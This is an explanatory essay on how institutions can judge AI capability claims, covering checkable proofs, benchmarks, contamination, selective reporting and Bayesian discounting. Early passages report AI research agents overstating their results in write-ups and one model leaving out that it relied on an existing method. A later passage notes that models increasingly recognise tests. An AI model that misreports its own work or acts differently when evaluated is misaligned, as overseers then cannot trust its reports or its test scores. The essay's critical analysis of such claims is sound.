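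Institutions that discount company announcements now have another reason for caution, because the AI system that did the work may also have written the account of it and may have overstated the results. Epoch AI caught this problem by reading the notes and checking every result, which took human time that automation was supposed to save.

Newer models did better but did not fully succeed. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method it took from a partial copy of SDPO. Astra never mentioned SDPO in its report, though it had searched its starting code for the name. Its training data probably included the SDPO paper, so its score is poor evidence of invention. The result does suggest that these models have difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

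The test also has a weakness as a measure of how far AI is behind people, because Epoch AI chose SDPO after researchers had shown that it worked. Nobody knows how many other human ideas failed that year, and a human team with 3,000 chip hours and no knowledge of SDPO might well have failed too. The models' failure to match one good paper therefore doesn't show that they are worse than a typical researcher.

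Another experiment reduces this problem by using unpublished papers and asking the people who wrote them to judge the agents' work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two cases in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer a paper's central question. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are a very small sample, but the failure resembles the one Epoch AI found.

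These findings may soon be out of date. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is "far from automating AI R&D", but they also call progress exceptionally fast and say the models did far better than models from a year earlier would have. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities relevant to AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. The Remote Labor Index also showed that scores can be low and still rise steeply.

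### Who found the enzymes?

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. Bacteria use CRISPR to defend against viruses, and biologists have adapted it to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system did.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, then said Anthropic's discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told the New York Times that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that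 its biology team could not see them.

Mestre's objection affects the announcement's claims differently. If the Copenhagen team had already found the same enzymes, there is stronger evidence that the enzymes are real, but the claim to have found them first is weaker. The earlier discovery wouldn't settle whether Claude could find them unaided, since two groups searching the same databases can make the same discovery independently. Whether Claude led the work depends on the instructions people gave it and how they chose among its results.

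A full record of the search, including every human instruction, would resolve most of the uncertainty, and dated files from Copenhagen would show who was first. Without them, an institution can reasonably believe that Claude helped find something interesting and suspend judgement on how much it did alone. A literature search would have exposed the Erdős error, but it could not have found the Copenhagen work, which was unpublished.

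### Does AI make programmers more productive?

In July 2025 METR published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025), a trial with 16 programmers who knew their software projects well. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

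The second finding has held up better than the first, and it is a lasting reason to distrust people's impressions of how much time AI saves them, including those that companies collect in surveys. The 19% slowdown applied to experts working on familiar projects with early-2025 tools. METR stated that the trial did not show that AI fails to speed up most programmers, but many people repeated the result as if it did.

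*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, published by METR in February 2026, reported that its follow-up study had been hampered because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the data would understate its benefit. Even so, programmers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include no effect. METR thought it likely that AI now sped programmers up but considered the data too weak to determine by how much.

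Two studies from 2026 measured output instead of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 programmers at a firm where managers had told them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per programmer doubled, and the share that colleagues later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that the extra code was not simply broken, but weaker evidence that the programmers did twice as much useful work, because people with a target for the number of changes can split one change into two.

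According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. With a 180% increase in coding activity, programmers were doing more than twice as much coding per release as before.

These results are compatible because they measure different things. METR timed single tasks, He and colleagues counted proposed changes, and Demirer's team counted what reached the public. A software company advertising the 180% and a sceptic citing the downloads could both be telling the truth. A finance ministry forecasting economic growth should give more weight to releases and use, but a safety group assessing how much code an AI can produce should look at the coding figures.

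### Why impact can lag behind capability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, offered an explanation before most of these results existed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't imply that AI's effects will be small.

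They separate several steps. Researchers first improve a method, such as a language model. Companies then have to build products reliable enough to use, people have to learn when to use them, and finally organisations and laws have to change. Each step has its own pace, and a better model directly speeds up only the first. Factory owners, for example, gained little when they first replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

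Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They describe a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer reported good accuracy, but independent researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then the doctor had little need for a warning.

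The programming studies fit this account well. AI made code easier to produce, but people still had to review it, decide which products to build and find users. The freelance scores fit too, because a client who must check everything saves less than one would expect from the pass rate.

The account fits less well when a capability can have a large effect without many people adopting it. OpenAI's model changed the status of hundreds of mathematical problems while it was still unavailable to the public, and no workplace had to reorganise first. An AI laboratory can use a new model in its own research the day training finishes, without having to persuade customers and often without having to satisfy a regulator. A criminal can also use a model to attack a computer network without anyone else adopting it.

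Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that even mathematics has bottlenecks. A proof that nobody understands has limited use for other mathematicians, and OpenAI says it will fund workshops and conferences to help people understand the major results. They could also point out that AI research needs chips and experiments as well as ideas. These are good reasons to expect some delay, but not a delay of decades in every field. Before relying on a lag between capability and impact, an institution should ask how many people would have to change what they do before the effect occurred, because a new way of running hospitals depends on millions of people and a dangerous misuse may depend on only one.

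### The claims by kind

The table sorts the claims by the kinds of statement that the contract company made, from a single success to a forecast.

| Kind of claim | Who and when | What they said | What checking found | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it once | Weil, October 2025 | GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems | It had found existing solutions | False |
| Did it once | OpenAI, October 2026 | Solutions or progress on 372 problems | Three manuscripts withdrawn, 14 repaired, many proofs in Lean | Largely stands |
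| Did it once | Anthropic, September 2026 | Claude agents found a new enzyme system | A Copenhagen team reports the same finding, unpublished | Priority and independence disputed |
| Did it once | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in Owen and Bye, October 2026 | They had invented better training methods | Chance variation and borrowed ideas | False or greatly overstated |
| Does it reliably | Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025 | The best agent completes 2.5% of freelance projects | Accurate at the time | Out of date, now 41.3% |
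| Does it reliably | Owen and Bye, October 2026 | AI is far from automating AI research | Two further case studies agree | Stands, on few tests |
| Works in ordinary conditions | Becker and colleagues, July 2025 | AI slowed 16 expert programmers by 19% | Later data suggest a gain of uncertain size | Probably out of date |
| Works in ordinary conditions | He and colleagues, July 2026 | Proposed code changes doubled at one firm | No rise in the share reversed | Stands for that firm |
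| Changes an industry | Demirer and colleagues, 2026 | Coding rose far more than software releases | Downloads did not rise to match | Stands |
| Forecast | Amodei, March 2025 | AI would write 90% of code within six months | About half at Google, 90% at Anthropic by Amodei's account | Missed in general, roughly met at Anthropic |

These ten rows can't provide a reliable success rate because they were selected for attracting attention or having a clear outcome, and claims often attract attention by being spectacularly right or wrong. Mathematics and programming are over-represented because their results are easy to check, and vague promises are missing because nobody can score them. Finding a base rate would require listing every capability claim that a set of companies and critics made in a chosen month, before knowing the outcomes, and checking every claim a year later.

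## What evidence separates a real capability shift from hype?

An institution rarely knows how often similar claims have come true, so it has to judge the evidence for each new claim. It can start by asking how easily the same evidence could exist if the claim were false. For example, a company can film an impressive demonstration of a system that usually fails, but it cannot publish a correct proof of a previously unproved theorem unless a person or machine has found one.

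### Strong evidence, starting with the strongest

The strongest evidence is an output that anyone can check, such as a proof in Lean or a repaired program, because the developer's motives don't affect the result of the check. Such outputs are most useful when checking them takes far less work than producing them. For example, finding the prime factors of a very large number can take years, but checking them by multiplication takes a moment.

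A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from the definitions in the code, but a person still has to confirm that those definitions match the problem in the headline. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists affirmed the computer-checked version of OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the physics of subatomic forces. OpenAI had appointed the physicists and had not released the 1,147-page written proof. The computer had already settled the logic, but a company that wants outsiders to be as sure of the definitions should publish everything and let outsiders choose the reviewers.

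Most tasks don't produce an output that a computer can check. For these, the best evidence is performance on tasks the developer has not seen. If testers write the questions after training has finished and keep them private, the model can't have memorised the answers, and the developer can't have tuned the model to that test. The new questions need to be as hard as the old ones, or the comparison will be misleading.

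When an independent evaluator tests a model, the developer no longer chooses which tests to run or which results to publish. The evaluator needs to be able to run the strongest version of the model, change its settings and switch off safeguards that block answers. Without that access, even the evaluator may not know what a score means. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its safety filters blocked some test questions. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, testers could count a blocked question as a failure or let an older model, Opus 4.8, answer it. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of tasks. Counting blocked questions as failures makes Fable 5 look less able than it is, while using the older model mixes two models' abilities in one score. Outsiders could not test Mythos 5 at all, because Anthropic had not released it to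 the public.

Similar results from rival laboratories are also evidence of a real capability shift, since two companies are unlikely to make the same mistake or use the same trick. Bengio and colleagues report that in July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad under competition-like conditions. That made it much harder to dismiss either result as a fluke. But rivals often train on the same public data and use similar methods, so a second team provides stronger evidence by repeating the work with its own tasks than by reporting a good score on the same public benchmark.

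Performance on ordinary work depends on much besides the model, so it is weaker evidence of what a model can do, though it is often closest to what an institution wants to know. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that led its capabilities index.

A report on how well a model does ordinary work should include its reliability and cost. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the model ranks first of 74 on an index of economically useful tasks, but it took 44 minutes and cost $26.54 per task. If a system costs $25 per attempt and succeeds half the time, each success costs $50 on average, and someone also has to check which attempts succeeded. High costs may not last, however. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes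 that this model was considerably cheaper than the previous version, but thinks it is not much better than Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes.

This order ranks evidence that an ability exists, but some institutions should rank evidence differently. A hospital buying a system should look first at how it performs on ordinary work. A safety group worried about one dangerous task may need only one output that it can check.

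### Weak signs

A demonstration shows that a system worked at least once on a task its developer chose, such as translating the easy sentences in the 1954 demonstration.

Selected examples have the same weakness, though some are still good evidence. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists difficult software migrations, three working electronic devices, two solved problems in black-hole physics, and a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, completed in 30 hours. It doesn't matter that Anthropic selected the Fermat proof, because a proof checker can confirm it. The devices are harder to interpret without knowing how many other designs failed and how much the engineers helped. Customer testimonials are weaker still, because the company chooses the customers, and Mowshowitz thought that AI had written the testimonials for this launch.

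Funding may speed up later progress, but it is weak evidence of what a system can do today, since investors may have seen the same demonstration as everyone else. Press attention is even weaker evidence, because a hundred articles about one announcement may contain only the announcement's own evidence.

Weak evidence can be revealing when strong evidence would be easy to provide. A company that claims its model writes flawless software could publish some of that software. If it releases only a video, it either overlooked this option or had a reason not to publish. The reason may be good, such as keeping a dangerous method secret, but the institution should ask what it is.

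### Why a success and a failure count differently

One verified success shows that a system can do a task, but a failure shows only that the version tested did not do it when elicited in that way.

Small weaknesses in a test can add up to a large underestimate of a model's capability. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with nine choices that testers make, such as which model to use, how long it may reason and which tools it gets. If each choice preserves 95% of the model's best performance, the test captures 63% of it (0.95^9), and if each preserves 90%, only 39%. The calculation treats the losses as independent, which they call a simplification, since a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another.

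A success is also limited evidence because it may be lucky, or genuine but rare. A system that guesses will answer half of all yes-or-no questions correctly, though it will almost never guess a long proof. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which models got their highest scores from answers they were unlikely to produce, so they could do the tasks but would usually fail. A system that succeeds on 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. One success may be enough if a computer can recognise the good answer, but otherwise a person has to read all 100 answers.

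Hidden human help is harder to rule out. People may have picked a problem that suited the system, supplied a hint halfway through, or thrown away the bad attempts. A complete log exposes most of this, but having another group repeat the work from written instructions is a better test.

A developer can also test too narrow a range of tasks. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% about Ethiopia. A developer that had tested only the questions about the United States could have claimed that its model understood everyday culture without misreporting any result.

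Repeated failure is evidence of a limit when testers have tried hard to get the system to succeed. A system with a 3% success rate has less than a 5% chance of failing all of 100 independent attempts (0.97 to the power of 100), so a hundred failures are good evidence that the success rate in that set-up is below 3%. To draw a broader conclusion, testers have to vary the set-up. They can use the best available models, provide tools and plenty of computing power, try many prompts and train the model further on similar tasks. If several teams that want the system to succeed do all this and it keeps failing for the same reason, the most likely explanation is that current models can't do the task.

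A test result needs a date, and testers have to consider whether the model performed as well as it could. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test could miss a dangerous ability.

### How benchmarks mislead

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, chance differences can look like progress. For example, a score of 80% on 100 independent questions has a standard error of four percentage points, so a rival model's higher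 score of 84% may be due to chance.

The review left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference, and it predates the newest ones. Some later tests are much closer to ordinary work, such as the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects.

Contamination occurs when test questions or answers appear in a model's training data. It can happen unintentionally, because developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, which includes many benchmarks. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions on a test and has also memorised the answers to a random 30%. It will score 72%, because it gets the memorised questions right and solves 60% of the rest. Bengio and colleagues report that most developers do not track or disclose contamination.

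Researchers can leak benchmark questions too. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit of 255 studies of ChatGPT, which found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to the models in a single year. Even if no question leaks, developers keep the training methods that raise scores on a popular benchmark, so over time they adapt their models to that test more than to the skill it is meant to measure.

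Testers can detect contamination by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Researchers did this for GSM8K, a benchmark of primary-school maths problems, and models scored significantly lower on the new questions. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of primary-school maths. They recommend that benchmark designers hold back some questions and put a distinctive string of text, called a canary, in the files so that others can check whether a model has trained on them.

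A benchmark may also measure something other than what its name suggests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how each benchmark ranked the models. Tests of different capabilities often agreed as closely as tests of the same one, although two reasoning tests should agree more with each other than with a knowledge test. Tests of the same safety property often agreed only weakly. BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests. Companies often report no other bias test when they release a model, so a government that reads a good BBQ score as evidence of fairness may be learning mainly that the model reasons well.

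These correlations don't prove that the benchmarks are faulty. Two tests of bias may disagree because they measure different kinds of bias, and reasoning and knowledge may improve together as models get better. An institution can still treat high scores across many capability tests as a sign of a generally stronger model, but it should be more careful about concluding that one specific skill has improved.

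Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that no score measures capability directly. A score summarizes right and wrong answers, and inferring an ability from it requires a theory of what being capable means. Most evaluators assume that capability is average performance, with every question counting equally, but they rarely say so.

Two systems with the same average score can differ in ability if their test questions differed in difficulty. Suppose one system for reading contracts classifies 80% of standard clauses correctly and a rival classifies 80% of unusual ones correctly. Item response theory, which examiners use to assess people, gives each question a difficulty *b* and each test-taker an ability *a*. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). If standard clauses have a difficulty of −1 and unusual ones a difficulty of 1, the first system's ability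 is about 0.4 and the rival's about 2.4. The formula then predicts that the first system will classify only 35% of unusual clauses correctly, while the rival will classify 97% of standard ones correctly.

Jo and Wilson applied several theories to the answers of seven openly available models. Under one theory, poor film recommendations resulted from weak social reasoning. Under another, which included gaps in the models' knowledge of the world as a possible cause, the same answers led to much higher estimates of social reasoning. Average accuracy and item response theory produced mostly similar rankings, though, so choosing between those two may matter less for deciding which model is ahead than for saying what it is better at.

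Engineers can reasonably use benchmarks as quick tools, without a theory behind them, to compare two versions of a model. The lack of a theory becomes a problem when a legislator reads the score as a fact about what AI can do. Jo and Wilson suggest that evaluators publish a card stating what a higher score means, which skills the tasks need and which conditions the test held fixed. An institution can ask for the same information when there is no card.

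Even a clean and well-named benchmark may not predict performance in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) calls this the "evaluation gap" and describes a coding agent whose programs worked but needed significant human effort on documentation, formatting and quality before anyone could use them in a real project. Another study found that a pop-up advertisement could derail an agent's task. Newer agents may handle pop-ups well, but tests will always leave out some of the complications of real work. The best remedy is to compare test scores with results at work to find out which tests predict those results.

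### Is it a jump or the next step in a trend?

A new record may only continue the existing trend, and institutions can use the Epoch Capabilities Index to check whether it does. Epoch AI fits a straight line through the scores of the models that were the best when they came out. Since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared, the line has risen about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier kinds of model.

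Thirteen models set records on the trend line between September 2024 and June 2026, so a new record alone is not notable. Fable 5 took the top score in June 2026 with 162.5, up from the 161.7 that GPT-5.5 Pro scored seven weeks earlier. That gain of 0.8 points was less than the nearly two points the trend predicted. Each score was also uncertain by about three points either way, so it was unclear whether Fable 5 was better.

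To identify a jump, someone must first forecast where the next record should fall. Epoch AI's trend line gives a score of 168 for 12 November 2026, with a 90% range from 164 to 174. On 11 November, its newsletter *The Epoch Brief* reported that Anthropic's new Fable 5.2 had scored 174. That is six points above the line, about five months ahead of the trend, and at the top of the range. If the old trend still held, about one record in twenty would land above the range, so the result suggests a jump but doesn't establish one. The forecast is also less certain because the most recent model used to fit the line was five months old.

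OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index, so the high score is unlikely to be a quirk of one company's model. The next few record scores will be better evidence of whether the pace of progress has changed. It probably has if they stay well above the old trend line, but if they return to it, Fable 5.2 was only temporarily ahead of the trend.

The acceleration in 2024 is better established because it appeared in two measures, though its date and size differed between them. Epoch AI found that the best index score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, and that the length of tasks that models could complete in METR's tests began growing 40% faster that October.

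A steady trend can also produce a real shift. A firm may have no use for an AI model that reads contracts until the model makes fewer than one serious mistake in 100 leases. Once gradual improvement takes the model past that threshold, the firm's work may change quickly without any jump in the index. A general index averages over many skills, so it may also barely move when a model suddenly improves at one of them, such as breaking into computers. Institutions that worry about a particular ability need a trend line for that ability.

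### An announcement and a dismissal

A hypothetical developer announces that its new model finds and repairs serious security flaws in widely used software without human help. It publishes a video of the model repairing a web server, a score of 91% on a public benchmark of past flaws, praise from three customers, and a list of 40 flaws that the model found in current programs. The programs' maintainers have confirmed 31 of the flaws.

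The 31 confirmed flaws are by far the best evidence. Anyone can run the code that triggers them, and the model could hardly have memorised flaws that nobody had reported. An official should accept that the system can find serious flaws. The benchmark score adds little, because the model may have memorised past flaws and their repairs from descriptions that are easy to find online, and the film and the praise add almost nothing.

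The claim about human help needs separate evidence. Suppose the official asks for the logs and learns that engineers chose the 40 reports from 1,000 the model wrote. If all the others were wrong, only about 3% of the reports were right. A volunteer reading them all would find the system useless, but an attacker could have a computer test all 1,000 overnight. A security agency should therefore be more worried than the developer would like, even though a buyer should be less impressed.

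The official also needs to know how many of the model's repairs the maintainers accepted, since a model that can find a flaw can't necessarily fix it. To see whether the new model is a jump in capability, someone could test the previous one on the same programs with the same computing budget. If the old model finds 25 of the 31 flaws, the new one probably continues an existing trend.

A professor then replies that AI cannot find security flaws that matter, citing a study in which a model examined 50 programs with known serious flaws and found none of those flaws. The 31 confirmed flaws already refute the claim as stated, but the official should still look at the study. It used a small model from early 2025, gave it one instruction per program and did not let it run the code. Safety filters blocked 20 of the requests, and the study counted these as failures. The other 30 attempts found nothing,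 but that can't rule out a success rate of nearly 10%, even for this weak set-up.

The study is still useful to a small company planning to check its software by pasting it into a cheap chatbot. The professor could also make a stronger case for a narrower claim, for example that models miss flaws that arise only when two programs interact. If several teams gave the best models tools, a week of computing and no safety filters, and the models still found none of 100 such flaws, the official would have good reason to believe the professor, and to have someone repeat the test when the next model came out.

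## How large should the discount be?

A regulator who has separated the strong evidence for a claim from the weak still has to decide how far to believe the claim. Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate this from two numbers. The prior is the probability the regulator gave the claim before seeing a new piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

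The arithmetic is easiest with odds. Odds of 1 to 9 mean one chance that a claim is true for every nine that it is false, or a probability of 10%. To account for new evidence, the regulator multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio.

### A worked example

Suppose the contract company announces that its new system can negotiate a supply contract without a lawyer, and the regulator thinks that about 10% of claims this ambitious are true (all numbers here are illustrative). If the claim is true, the company has a 90% chance of announcing it. If it is false, the chance is still 30%, because the staff may have fooled themselves or the marketing department may have exaggerated a modest result. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 30, or 3, which raises the probability that the claim is true from 10% to 25%.

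An independent laboratory then tests the system, and it passes. A system that can do the job would pass 80% of the time, and one that can't would pass 5%. Finally, a well-known critic dismisses the result. The critic would do this 60% of the time if the claim were true and 90% if it were false.

| Evidence (illustrative numbers) | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
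|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| The company announces it | 90% | 30% | 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| The system passes an independent test | 80% | 5% | 16 | 48 to 9 | 84% |
| A critic dismisses it | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 32 to 9 | 78% |

Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 such claims, 100 are true and 900 are false. Companies announce 90 of the true ones and 270 of the false ones, so 90 of the 360 announcements, or 25%, are true.

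The test result changes the regulator's estimate far more than the company's praise or the critic's dismissal does, because it depends much more on whether the claim is true. Praise or dismissal that was likely whether or not the claim was true should change the estimate very little. If the critic would dismiss the system 90% of the time in both cases, the dismissal should not change the estimate at all.

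An unexpected statement from the same person can matter a lot. This critic accepts 40% of true claims but only 10% of false ones, so their approval would have raised the probability that the claim was true from 84% to 96%. A failed test would have lowered the probability from 25% to about 7%.

The regulator can multiply the ratios only if each piece of evidence adds something new. Suppose three newspapers repeat the company's announcement without checking it. Someone who counted each article as another threefold increase would reach 90% before anyone had tested the system.

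The regulator's numbers are guesses, but other people can see them, which they can't do when someone guesses by believing or dismissing an announcement on instinct. The regulator can also try a range of numbers. If the ratio for the announcement is between 1.5 and 5, the probability after the announcement is between 14% and 36%, so the regulator should wait for the test before relying on the system.

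### Interests, penalties and track records

A company with a strong interest in being believed may announce a success whether or not it has one. If the chance of a false announcement were 60% instead of 30%, the likelihood ratio would fall from 3 to 1.5, and the regulator's estimate of the probability that the claim is true would be 14% instead of 25%. The company's interest makes the announcement weaker evidence, but it does not make the claim less likely than it was before the announcement.

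A penalty for being wrong has the opposite effect. If customers could expose a false claim within a week, the company might make one only 5% of the time. The ratio would then be 18, and the announcement alone would raise the probability from 10% to 67%.

A test of Anthropic's Mythos model supports the critics who advise reading every model release as advertising, because the test's most striking figure is badly misleading on its own. Anthropic reported that Mythos turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 72% of attempts, against about 1% for an earlier model. But the testers had removed some of the browser's important defences, and Mythos nearly always relied on the same two flaws, which Firefox's developers have since fixed. Without those two flaws, its full success rate was 4.4%.

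However, Anthropic also published the 4.4%. Companies sometimes also describe their own mistakes and their products' dangers at length, which is unlikely to help them sell software to businesses. So it makes sense to read a release's headline as advertising, but not to ignore the rest of the release.

False claims also damage a company's reputation when outsiders can check them easily. After Kevin Weil's mistaken post about ten Erdős problems, OpenAI faced a public backlash. Seven months later, when the company announced a genuine result, eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reminded readers of the earlier episode. The risk of a backlash did not prevent the mistake, but the backlash gave OpenAI a reason to be more careful, and the company released outside mathematicians' remarks with the new result.

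OpenAI also publicly corrected itself over First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not yet published. The company posted its model's attempts in February 2026. *First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company first thought its attempt at problem 2 was likely correct, then concluded from outside analysis that it was wrong. OpenAI still thought at least five of the ten attempts had a high chance of being right. An institution could reasonably have given these claims considerable weight from the start, because the company had published the proofs and experts were bound to read them. It should give much less weight to a company's statement that its model will "transform" an industry, because nobody can prove such a statement wrong.

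A source's track record helps to estimate how often it makes false claims, but only if the past claims are of the same kind as the new one. A company that has been right about ten mathematical proofs has shown that it checks proofs, but it may still be careless when it predicts how soon law firms will use its products.

### How many attempts were there?

A company can also mislead with a true report of a fair test if it took the test many times. Suppose the contract company submits twenty versions of its system to the laboratory and publishes only the best result. If none can really negotiate, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. A company with a capable system would almost certainly get a pass, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.6 instead of 16. The regulator should raise its estimate that the system is capable from 25% to about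 34%, not to 84%.

Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a few companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests. The researchers also entered their own models on the real site and found that submitting several versions could bring an advantage even when the models were identical.

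A computer-checked proof is reliable even if failed attempts go unreported, but readers need to know how many attempts failed to estimate the chance of solving the next problem. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems and said each cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. At $2,000 per attempt, a research funder could expect to pay $2,000 per solution if OpenAI solved every problem it tried, but $100,000 if it solved one in fifty.

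At the start of the year, one in fifty was about the right success rate to assume for AI attempts at the Erdős problems. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of these attempts that showed a success rate of 1% to 2%. People following the news saw mainly the successes. The mathematician Terence Tao has complained that companies announce successes and not failures. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator".

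Their remedy was to choose the problems in advance. Bloom picked 68 open Erdős problems for their interest and difficulty, and five AI models attempted them with a budget of up to $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, and the others solved none. But selection can also make AI look weaker. Bloom chose from the problems still open in August, which excluded those AI had already solved. The models also had to write proofs in Lean, so a model could have found a correct argument and still failed. The 3% is therefore a good estimate of the success rate, at that price, on hard problems that earlier attempts had failed to solve, but a poor one for open problems in general.

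In October OpenAI disclosed that it had tried about 4,000 problems. Institutions can require companies to disclose how many systems, prompts and problems they tried. A company may have a good reason not to answer, but institutions should then assume the number is fairly large.

### Taking the outside view

Bayes' rule needs a prior, and the example assumed one of 10% without evidence. One way to estimate a prior is reference-class forecasting, which starts from a set of past cases that someone judges comparable to the present one. This set is the reference class, and the share of its claims that turned out true is the base rate, which can serve as the prior.

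The psychologist Daniel Kahneman used to tell a story about helping to write a school curriculum in Israel. The team members' estimates of how long it would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. When someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar projects had gone, the expert recalled that about 40% of those teams had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years. The expert also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

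The expert's estimates differed so much because the expert made the first by thinking about the plan (Kahneman's "inside view") and the second by looking at the record of similar projects (the "outside view"). Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, describes a systematic way to take the outside view. A forecaster finds a class of similar past projects, works out how their results were distributed, and then decides where the new project belongs in that distribution.

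Flyvbjerg's evidence comes from transport, where railways cost on average 45% more than planners forecast and attracted about half as many passengers as forecast. The errors leaned heavily in one direction, and cost forecasts had not become more accurate in 70 years. Errors caused by poor data should have fallen in both directions and shrunk as methods improved. Flyvbjerg blames a mixture of honest optimism and deliberate misrepresentation by people competing for money. A forecaster using the outside view does not need to separate the two, because the record includes the effects of both. But promoters who misrepresent their costs can also choose a flattering reference class, so someone else should choose it.

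Institutions also have to avoid counting evidence twice. The 5% base rate for promising biomedical findings comes from claims already published in leading journals. An institution that uses this rate as its prior can't then treat a new claim's publication in a leading journal as a reason to raise it.

### The British Treasury's official discount

The UK government has used a discount of this sort for more than twenty years. The Treasury's *Green Book* explains how officials should judge whether a project is worth its cost. The *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* lists percentages to add to a project's estimated cost and duration. These percentages are based on a 2002 study of how far past projects had overrun.

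| Type of project | Added to cost | Added to duration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings, such as offices | 24% | 4% |
| Non-standard buildings, such as specialist hospitals | 51% | 39% |
| Standard civil engineering, such as most new roads | 44% | 20% |
| Non-standard civil engineering, such as innovative railways | 66% | 25% |
| Equipment and development, including software and "leading edge" projects | 200% | 54% |

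Officials start with these figures, which are called upper bounds although they are averages of past overruns. The burden of proof falls on the people seeking the money, because officials can reduce the figures only when independently verified evidence shows that the project's managers have dealt with the usual causes of overruns.

In an example from HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), officials expect an unusual piece of infrastructure to cost £100 million, so they add 66% and plan for £166 million. They then spend £10 million to prevent a risk that would cost £30 million. This reduces the addition from £66 million to £36 million and the total, including the £10 million, to £146 million. A company selling an AI system could similarly earn a smaller discount by paying for an independent test.

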